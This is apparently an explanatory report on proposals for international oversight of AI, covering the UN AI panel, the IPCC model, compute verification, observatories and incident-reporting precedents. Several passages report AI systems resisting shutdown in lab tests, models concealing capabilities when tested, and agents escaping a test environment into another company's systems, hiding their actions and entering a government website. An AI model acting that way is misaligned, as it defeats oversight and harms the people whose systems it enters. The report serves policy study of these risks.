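# International Monitoring Bodies for Geopolitical AI Risk: Models, Precedents and the Prospects for UN Oversight

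## What an international monitoring body does

An international monitoring body is an organisation that governments set up together to gather information about an activity in many countries and report on it to all of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material. No equivalent body can check the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that states and companies are building, although the failure or misuse of these systems could harm people in other countries. Some proposals would create a scientific panel that reads the research. Others would create an inspectorate that enters data centres, which would require governments to permit far more.

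### Why AI counts as an international risk

Geopolitical AI risks are dangers from AI that cross borders or arise from rivalry between states. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body, argues that AI's supply chains and uses cross borders, so no state or group of states can expect to control it alone. Debate about these risks usually focuses on races to develop AI, misuse, military escalation and loss of control.

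Racing means each state lowers its safety standards because it fears a rival will not keep to them. For example, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter rules on large-scale AI, each worried about falling behind.

Misuse of AI in one country can harm people in another because software crosses borders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who report to UN member states (the UN Panel), describes how an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. Defenders can use such a discovery to repair their systems, but a criminal with the same model can use it to attack a hospital on another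 continent.

AI could cause military escalation if two hostile navies each let a system classify radar contacts and recommend a response. One system might mistake an exercise for an attack, and its navy would move ships in response. The other side's system would react to that movement, and the fleets could be exchanging fire before any officer had checked the first reading.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop or correct it. The UN Panel notes that AI systems have violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that developers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. A system that escaped control in one country could reach computers in any other through the internet.

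### Frontier models and where companies build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The definition has to be relative because capabilities improve quickly. According to the UN Panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, so a rule that defined "frontier" by a fixed score would soon cover ordinary products. Some developers keep their models on their own servers, while others publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and cannot recall them afterwards.

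Developers produce those weights in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process huge quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the weights. Compute is the processing power this takes, counted in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It equals the number of chips, times the operations each can do per second, times the share of that speed they reach in practice, times the seconds they run. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 60 days, would perform roughly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run also needs a building and a lot of electricity. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that chips equal to 15 million of Nvidia's H100 processors draw more than 10 gigawatts. At that ratio, 50,000 of them would draw at least 33 megawatts. Would-be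 monitors care about compute because, unlike an algorithm, it requires physical space and generates bills for equipment and power.

AI computing power is concentrated in very few places. According to the UN Panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and China had 15%, which left 10% for everyone else. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, published the same split for May 2025, and the two figures probably come from the same data. Notable models were more evenly distributed, with 59 produced by American institutions in 2025, 35 by Chinese ones and 13 by the rest of the world. Private firms accounted for 91% of the total. Further up the supply chain, a single company can hold 80% or more of a market: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing them for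 AI.

An inspectorate that opened tomorrow would start with an uncertain estimate of China's share of AI compute. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because the data cover few systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, puts China's share by ownership at just over 5% at the end of 2025. These estimates can all be right, because location, deliveries and ownership are different measures. Smuggling is harder to account for. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025,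 and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute China has.

### Four functions

People who call for "oversight" of AI may have any of four jobs in mind. Assessment means summarising published or volunteered evidence for governments, with no power to demand information. Monitoring means continuously collecting information about what states and companies are doing. Verification means checking whether a party's declaration or promise is true, with a known chance of catching a false one. Enforcement means penalising a party that has broken a rule.

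| Function | Information the body needs | Who must consent | What the body can say at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Published research, plus whatever companies and governments volunteer | Nobody for published work; the owner for anything else | How strong the evidence of a danger is, and where experts disagree |
| Monitoring | A steady flow of data on chips, data centres, models and incidents | Nobody for data visible from outside; the host state or company for data from inside | What appears to be happening, where, and how fast it is changing |
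| Verification | A declaration or promise, plus independent evidence to test it against | The state under inspection, usually in advance and by treaty | Whether the declaration is true, false or impossible to test |
| Enforcement | A finding that other states believe | The states that will impose the cost; the offender only where the penalty comes from a treaty it joined | What the offender will lose, and what it must do to get it back |

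Assessment is the easiest function to set up, and it already exists both inside and outside the UN. For *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) brought together more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. But assessors lack access. The UN Panel points out that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. A panel that depends on the same data cannot assess what developers leave out.

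Monitoring can go further without anyone's permission. In Epoch AI's analysis of trade data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, and it cannot show who bought the chips or what they did with them. That information has to come from someone with inside knowledge who agrees to supply it. States have sometimes agreed to extensive monitoring. A United Nations report on verification notes that the treaty banning nuclear tests led to a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

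UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites a group of government experts who define verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Verification is therefore possible only where a party has obligations. For AI, Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the declaring party claims, and that no undeclared uses exist in either known or hidden data centres.

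A monitoring body also needs to check that a country's list of declared data centres is complete. Suppose a country declares 100 data centres, one of which is breaking the rules, and inspectors visit ten at random every three months. If they recognise every violation they see, they have a 10% chance of finding this one in each round and about a 34% chance over a year (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>). States can pay for more visits if they want a higher chance, but no number of visits to declared sites will find a violation at a data centre missing from the list.

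A separate organisation can handle enforcement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats it as a separate problem outside the paper's scope. Baker and colleagues see a danger in combining monitoring with enforcement, since a device that can both monitor a chip and switch it off gives its controller a great deal of power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a device.

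### One undeclared training run

A group of states could promise to declare every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP before it starts. A company in one of those states could then fill a new data centre with 50,000 chips, train a model for 60 days using ten times that much compute, and declare nothing.

An assessment panel would learn nothing while the chips were running. If the company later released the model and published test results, the panel could discuss them in its next report and say whether the model made cyberattacks easier, for example. If the company kept the model for its own use, the panel might never hear of it.

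A monitoring body would have a better chance of finding the data centre. Its staff might notice the building in satellite images, the chips in customs records, or 33 megawatts of new demand on the local grid. They could publish the location and an estimate of its capacity. They could not confirm that a training run had taken place, because a data centre used to answer questions from millions of users also draws power around the clock.

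Inspectors with verification powers would check the state's declarations for that location, find no entry, and ask to go in. They could then compare the computation in the chips' records with the amount the chips could have done in that time. The state would need to explain a gap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It might refuse them entry, but Baker and colleagues observe that an agreement can define refusal as a violation in itself, which the inspectors could then report.

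Enforcement would begin only after the finding. The other states would decide how to respond, perhaps by cutting off chip sales until the company handed over the model for testing. If too few were willing to accept the losses involved, the finding would stand but lead to no action.

### What counts as a UN body

The term "UN body" covers organisations with very different powers. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can create panels and hold debates, but its resolutions do not bind states on matters such as AI. It appointed the UN Panel in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. The vote was 117 to 2, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026). The Security Council has 15 members and can order every state to apply sanctions, but any of its five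 permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such a decision. The Council therefore could not punish the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI, over an AI agreement against that country's will.

The Secretariat is the UN's staff, led by the Secretary-General, who can make proposals and persuade states but cannot compel them. António Guterres is stepping down after a decade in the post (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). On 23 November he urged states to agree by next year on a framework for AI risks with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Autonomous agencies such as the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, have their own founding treaties,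 member states, budgets and governing boards. They can employ specialists and exercise powers that their members have granted them.

### The missing technical presence

None of these parts of the UN has engineers where companies build frontier AI. This is the main criticism in *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026), a PassBlue essay by Gabriel Accascina, a former director at the UN Development Programme. It appeared in July as governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, the UN's recurring meeting on AI governance. In Accascina's terms, borrowed from economics, the UN works on the demand side, studying what AI does to societies and how countries might benefit. On the supply side, where laboratories train, test and release models, it has no technical staff, no arrangement for evaluating training runs and no shared system for reporting incidents across borders.

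Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories. Accascina asks why the other 191 UN member states should go without that assurance. His strongest example is the US government's use of export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, it allowed about a hundred American institutions to use the model again. Other governments had no part in either decision.

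The contrast between demand and supply is slightly oversimplified, because the UN Panel's report discusses at length how developers test their models and why those tests can mislead. But the Panel relied on evidence that others had made available, as Accascina points out, and the UN AI Advisory Body had already acknowledged that no UN entity covers AI governance comprehensively.

Accascina's proposal is modest. The UN would create a small permanent evaluation unit from assets it already owns, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite the laboratories to extend to it the agreements they have with the British and American governments. He thinks they would accept, because a UN certificate would carry weight in markets where an American or British one does not. He admits that neither the United States nor China shows much interest in opening its laboratories, but answers that the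 United States and the Soviet Union looked just as unwilling in 1953, four years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work. That precedent shows that rivals can change their minds, but it gives no reason to expect that the United States and China will.

Even with their agreement, the unit would mostly do assessment, though with better evidence than the UN has now. It would test only the models that laboratories chose to submit, so a company that had trained a model on 50,000 undeclared chips could withhold it.

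## Scientific assessment: the climate panel and the UN's AI panel

Most plans for an international AI panel start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN organisations set up in 1988. The IPCC's authors review published climate research and tell its 195 member governments how far they can rely on it. The IPCC does no research of its own and cannot compel anyone to act. The UN Panel has the same job for AI, but no government approves anything it publishes, whereas governments approve the most widely read pages of every IPCC report.

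### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC's member governments first agree on an outline. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau, a group of scientists the governments elect, picks the authors. For the main reports of 2021 and 2022, the bureau chose 721 people from 2,858 nominees. They work without pay in three groups, which cover the physical science of the climate, the effects of warming, and ways to cut emissions. The authors rely on peer-reviewed research, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

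Outside experts review the first draft of a climate panel report. Experts and governments review the second, and review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The 2021 volume on physical science received about 78,000 comments. Governments then comment once more on the summary for policymakers, the short document that ministers and journalists read.

Finally, government delegates meet for a week or more and go through that summary line by line, with the lead authors in the room. Any delegation can challenge a sentence, and the delegates reword it until no one objects. The authors can refuse wording that the chapters behind the summary do not support. Delegates accept those chapters as a whole, without negotiating the text. The entire process usually takes five to seven years.

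### What government approval buys and costs

Governments find it hard to dispute a sentence they have approved. In 2021 the delegates, including those of oil exporters that had resisted such language for decades, agreed that it was "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". A negotiator who denied this at the next climate conference would be contradicting their own government. Pouget and colleagues think that approving the findings makes it easier for states to build them into their policies. They also think the meetings are useful because the officials who attend go on to deal with one another elsewhere.

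Approval also lets governments remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they deleted figures showing emissions by country income group from a summary, because some feared that rivals would use the groupings against them in treaty talks. The data stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. Critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

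For AI, the delay would be worse than the softened wording. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double eight to fifteen times in five years, and delegates would be approving text about systems that were no longer in use.

### How the UN Panel came about

The UN Panel began as a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over its terms, and the General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General then nominated 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegation objected to a UN role in governing AI. The United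 States, China and Germany have two members each on the panel, and 34 other countries have one each.

Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government. UN staff organise the meetings and help with drafting but do not review or approve the findings. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

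The resolution limits the Panel to non-military AI. The Panel therefore cannot assess whether AI makes armed escalation more likely, although that risk is one of the main reasons for wanting an international body. The limit also excludes the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where that use falls in the military domain.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the Panel with money and services, and its secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without them. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties would not prove that anyone had changed a finding, but they would matter a great deal because the Panel has no powers and depends on governments believing it.

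### What the Panel found

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, according to a UN transcript. On its page for the *Preliminary Report*, the Panel says the central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

Part of the problem is that AI capabilities are hard to measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be very hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once models have nearly mastered a test, it can no longer show which of them is more capable. Models may also detect that they are being tested and conceal what they can do. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain levels of risk, but the Panel notes that the developers set those levels themselves,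 without outside verification.

The Panel found benefits where people had prepared for the technology. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because a care network was already in place to treat them. The Panel cites conflicting evidence on jobs and draws no firm conclusion. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

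The Panel has similar doubts about regulation. Its members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes, and found that people who use them rarely measure whether they work. Governments face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, because acting now means relying on weak evidence, while waiting for better evidence may mean acting too late.

Since then the Panel has started publishing shorter papers between its annual reports. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first of these thematic briefs on 21 September. The brief is about AI agents that broke out of a test at OpenAI and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's members traced the deeper problem to today's training methods, which they think can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, break safety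 rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

OpenAI had disclosed the incident in July, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, so the Panel took about two months to assess it. A body that needed 195 governments to approve each line could not have worked that fast. The next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

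### The consensus rule

Ressa told reporters that the July report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", the minimum on which all 40 scientists agreed. She explained that scientists from different backgrounds move towards the centre when they have to agree, and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation.

The report sets out a looser rule, under which the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. Because the report contains no dissenting notes, a government cannot tell which findings all 40 members accept and which ones several of them doubted.

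Some evidence of the members' disagreements comes from *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides for former presidents of the General Assembly. It quoted Bengio in May as saying that most of the Panel worried more about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power. He expected the report to mention deception by AI systems but not the possible loss of control, because both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics resisted it. The published report does discuss loss of control, and warns that the risk grows significantly as AI agents gain autonomy. If the quotation is accurate, the members shifted within weeks. By September they had devoted a whole brief to loss of control, after a company supplied a real example.

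The consensus rule therefore delays alarming findings until there is public evidence that a sceptical member cannot easily dismiss, which works well when that evidence appears before the harm occurs.

### The ban on recommendations

The Panel's mandate also forbids it to prescribe policy. At the July launch, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before their release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. He said that people who had watched governments wrangle over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep evidence and recommendations separate. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

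In practice the members have not kept assessment completely separate from advice. They wrote two things that most readers would take as advice: that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for developers, governments and scientists to talk.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, objects more broadly that deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk is already a political choice. The Panel warns that a few companies hold too much power, but it also favours spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, which would have to rely on those same companies. This is a fair criticism of the chapters on development, but it applies less to the findings on security, since whether a model can break into a computer does not depend on anyone's politics.

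### A second report under the same chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in 2025 and 2026. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. They can comment on the report, but Bengio and his colleagues decide what to include. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The UK government says that neither industry nor governments influenced the content of the 2025 edition.

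| | IPCC | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who settles the final text | Governments, for the summary; authors, for the chapters | The 40 members, by broad consensus | The chair and the writers |
| Countries involved | 195 member governments | Members from 37 countries, whom the General Assembly appointed | 29 countries with advisers, plus the UN, EU and OECD |
| Subject | Climate science, impacts and ways to cut emissions | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
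| Time between reports | Five to seven years | One year, with briefs in between | About one year |

The narrower subject allows more technical depth but has drawn complaints. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative published a short dissent from the interim version, calling its general tone "excessively negative". They also criticise the process because Britain wrote the rules alone, most of the countries involved were rich, and the writers had no way to use classified or proprietary data.

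The UN Panel's report and the Safety Report reach the same conclusion, but governments should not count them as two independent opinions. They share a chair, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for several of its main points, including the evidence dilemma.

### Who should control the text

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments want assessments that fit political reality, but scientists can produce credible ones only without political interference. Oweke adds that a panel loses its authority if it gets this balance wrong.

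Pouget and colleagues thought no single body could satisfy both sides. A year before the General Assembly created the Panel, they proposed two bodies. The UN would copy the IPCC and produce a broad report every few years, with governments deeply involved in the drafting. A separate organisation, such as the OECD or a network of national AI safety institutes, would host independent scientists to write an annual report on the most advanced systems.

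Pouget and colleagues also considered other UN models. The UN's biodiversity panel involves governments in the scope and summary of its reports, but it accepts sources outside peer-reviewed journals, which would suit AI because so much AI research is published outside them. The UN's committee on atomic radiation consists of scientists who report to the General Assembly. Governments can comment on its drafts but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that the committee's model would suit AI, because radiation science changes slowly and the committee avoids economic questions.

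The Assembly nevertheless chose a model close to that of the radiation committee. Member states received a UN briefing on 19 June 2026, before publication, but had no vote on the text. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process inside the UN might weaken the content on risk and still fail to win governments over. The September brief suggests that they were too pessimistic about the content, but they may yet be right about governments. Two scientist-led reports on AI now exist, but none that governments have had to approve, so any government can praise the science in public and ignore it in negotiations.

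Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, tried to get both qualities from one institution. They proposed a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government, four working groups of similar size, and a council of 40 member states. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties. The groups would keep their work current by publishing preliminary findings twice a year without waiting for governments. The council would have a say only in the annual report, where it could add footnotes of dissent or change the wording if two-thirds of its members agreed.

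In the IPCC, one determined government can hold up a sentence for days. Under the two-thirds rule, a government on a council of 40 would need 26 others to change one. If it merely disagreed, it could record its objection in a footnote, where readers would see who objected and to what. The danger is that 27 governments might agree to delete an inconvenient finding, so the experts would need the right that IPCC authors have to reject wording that the evidence does not support. With that addition, the proposal seems better than the design the UN adopted, because governments would have to take a position on the findings and could not easily bury them.

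All these designs assume a single report about the whole world. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University describes this approach and three others in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. The UN can assess a risk globally, as it does for the climate. It can assess countries one at a time, as it does for famine, where a certain level of hunger can trigger intervention. It can ask governments to assess themselves and report back, as the World Health Organization does for epidemics. Or it can publish data and leave the analysis to each country.

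Fournier-Tombs expected the Panel to begin with the global approach, and it did. The weakness of this approach showed at the launch, when an Indian reporter asked how India was doing on the measures in the report and Bengio answered that the report did not look at particular countries. Self-assessment would fill that gap cheaply, but the least prepared countries would probably send the least reliable reports. The Panel found that most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to keep up with AI.

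### A danger known inside one company

None of these designs deals with unpublished evidence. In July 2026 the UN Panel wrote that AI was lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remained poorly understood. Suppose that in October testers at a company discover that an unreleased model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and the company keeps the result secret. The Panel's members could repeat their statement the following May in good faith, because it would still summarise the published research correctly, but every government that relied on it would underestimate the danger.

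Climate scientists seldom depend on companies for access to what they study. Anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and heatwaves are publicly observable. An AI company, however, can keep a model on its own servers and decide who learns what it can do.

The Panel could still extrapolate from public trends to warn that some company might soon have such a model, and repeat that outsiders cannot check developers' own risk thresholds. It could also ask companies directly. After the September brief, the Secretary-General encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the Panel, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. However, the company in this example would not have to answer.

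A confidential tip would not help much either. If the company told one member about the virus result, the other 39 would have to accept a claim they could not examine. An alarming claim with a secret source would fit neither the Panel's mandate to synthesise existing research nor its consensus rule, which requires the most evidence for the most contested findings.

The Panel's treatment of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, shows how much the Panel depends on the developer for evidence. Anthropic announced the model's abilities in April 2026, and the Panel described them in July, citing Anthropic's announcement and an article by engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. With the help of advanced models, Mozilla's monthly security fixes rose from 20 or 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. This evidence was valuable because it came from a second organisation,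 but Mozilla could test the model only because Anthropic let it.

Pouget and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which a trusted intermediary, perhaps a national AI safety institute, would receive companies' private data, remove commercially sensitive material and pass the rest to scientists. They mention reporting requirements and legal protection for companies that share information as ways to make this work. The reporting requirements would matter most, because without them a company could withhold the virus result from the intermediary as easily as from the Panel.

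### Do shared facts have to come first?

Defenders of the Panel can accept all this and still argue that assessment is the right place to start. Guterres told the Panel's first meeting that its work would help governments move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Pouget and colleagues describe shared scientific understanding as necessary but not sufficient for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation.

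The dates seem to support them. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and states adopted the UN climate convention in 1992. Its second report came out in 1995, two years before the Kyoto Protocol, and it completed its fifth in 2014, a year before the Paris Agreement. In each case, negotiators could debate who should cut emissions without first having to debate whether emissions warmed the planet.

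However, governments began making rules before the science was settled. In 1990 the IPCC thought that scientists would probably need at least another decade to detect human-caused warming unequivocally, but governments still signed the climate convention. In September 1987 they had also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole over Antarctica. That treaty required regular scientific reviews, and states tightened the limits as the evidence improved. Both cases suggest that governments need enough agreement to start, and that rules and assessment can then develop together.

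The IPCC's record is weaker on what governments do after they approve its findings. A reporter from the news agency AFP told the co-chairs in July that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the problem and it had not worked. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990. This shows that governments can approve a scientific finding and continue to do what caused the problem, though it does not prove that the IPCC failed, because nobody knows how high emissions would be without it. Governments can also withdraw from the process. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the IPCC and the climate convention, despite having approved the IPCC's summaries for more than 30 years.

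For AI, then, the case for starting with scientific assessment is strongest where governments disagree about the facts, such as whether an AI agent could escape human control. It is weaker where they agree about the danger and compete anyway. The United States and China could both accept that a certain model would be dangerous, and each could still want to build it first. To hold back, each would need to know what the other was building, and a panel that reads published research cannot provide that information.

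## Tracking AI and reporting incidents: the observatory model

An AI observatory would be a permanent organisation that gathers and publishes data on AI systems, their capabilities and the incidents they cause. Unlike the UN Panel, it would continuously collect its own data. It could not demand entry to a laboratory or data centre, as an inspectorate could. Its staff could count what is visible from outside, as Epoch AI does with chips, but for other data they would depend on companies and governments having a reason to share it.

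### Six jobs and who holds the data

In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, Mulgan, Malone and colleagues proposed an observatory with six jobs. They modelled it on the IPCC but wanted it to work much faster. It would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments. Different jobs would need data from different holders, whose reasons to share it also differ.

| Job | Who holds the data | Would they share it? |
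|---|---|---|
| A standard database of incidents | The developer, and the victim if it notices | Victims often would, to warn others. Developers risk lawsuits and new rules |
| A register of the AI systems with the largest effects, with rules on access to models | Developers, and the businesses and agencies that use the systems | Yes for products on sale, rarely for unreleased models |
| Shared data on spending, location and uses | Companies, investors, chip sellers and customs offices | In part. Stock market rules force some of it out, and the rest is a commercial or state secret |
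| Working groups on jobs, education, media and health | Statistics offices, employers, schools, hospitals and AI companies | Public bodies mostly would. Companies would choose the flattering figures |
| Model laws and policy options | Governments | Yes, since laws are public |
| An annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years | Researchers for past trends, companies for their own plans | Researchers would. Companies would be telling their rivals what comes next |

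An observatory could start by using public information to track model laws, social effects and investment. Incidents and unreleased models matter more for geopolitical risk, but the companies that hold data on them would usually lose by sharing it. Mulgan and colleagues recognised that developers keep much of the most important work secret, and one remedy they proposed was to copy American schemes that reward employees for reporting wrongdoing. Such rewards give employees a motive to share information even when their employer has none. But the best-known American schemes pay rewards out of government fines and rely on laws against dismissing informants, and an observatory would have no fines or laws of its own.

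Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, suggested a smaller UN AI Observatory to the UN's AI Advisory Body. The observatory would improve the science of testing AI, connect national AI safety institutes through a protected channel, and track harms, near misses and incidents across borders. The channel is the most realistic part, because each institute would receive other institutes' test results in return for sharing its own. Countries without an institute would gain the most, and Apollo Research doubted that every country would have a robust testing system within five years. The observatory would build on existing incident trackers and add some monitoring of its own.

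The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the main existing tracker. Its AI Policy Observatory collects national AI strategies and laws, which governments willingly supply. Its incident monitor uses software to search the world's news for stories about AI causing harm or nearly doing so, and groups the stories into events. This method needs nobody's consent and covers many countries, but it misses incidents that journalists have not heard about.

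Incidents can take months to appear in a public database. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page includes an entry dated 18 June 2026 for an OpenAI agent that entered non-public parts of an Australian government health website. The Australian government did not announce the breach until late September, so a search of the database that summer would not have found it.

### Nuclear accidents: a duty on states

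In some other fields, governments have made reporting compulsory. When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state with jurisdiction over the site must then immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, where and when. It must do so even if a private company runs the site.

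States have not always complied. On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan reported ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal not normally present in air. Other European stations also found it, and the pattern ruled out a reactor but fitted a plant that reprocesses spent fuel. The French nuclear regulator, ASN, noted in *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the agency it was the source, although the convention requires the responsible country to do so. Physics Today reported in *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* that scientists suspected the Mayak complex, but Russian officials denied it was the source. An international commission investigated the release, but its members could not reach a joint conclusion, which ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, said it regretted.

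The ruthenium did not endanger the public, so a government could argue that it had no duty to report it. The convention leaves that judgement to the state with the most reason to hide a release, and it sets no penalty for failing to report one. Other countries found out anyway because the wind carried the ruthenium to their detectors. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign computer leaves evidence only on the machines it uses, and the owners of those machines can withhold the records.

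### Disease outbreaks: the 24-hour rule

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations bind 196 states. When a government's health authorities learn of an unusual outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it against four criteria: whether its effect on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If it meets at least two, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours, even if the cause is unknown. The organisation can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.

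States wrote the current International Health Regulations in 2005, after China had taken about three months to report the first outbreak of SARS. The rules have made it harder for governments to stay silent, but they have not ended delays. On 31 December 2019, World Health Organization staff found a notice about pneumonia cases from the health commission in Wuhan. They asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received a reply on 3 January. Prompt reporting can also be expensive. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. A government that suspects an AI system of causing damage abroad would similarly worry about its exports.

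### Aviation: reports that protect the reporter

Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, the country where an aircraft crashes must investigate. It must promptly notify the countries where the airline is based and where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and each of them can send a representative to take part. Investigators should publish or circulate a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if they can. Their only purpose is to prevent another accident, so they do not assign blame. The rules also cover serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened.

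Some countries also collect reports of smaller mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty. This gives pilots a personal incentive to report that nuclear operators and health ministries lack.

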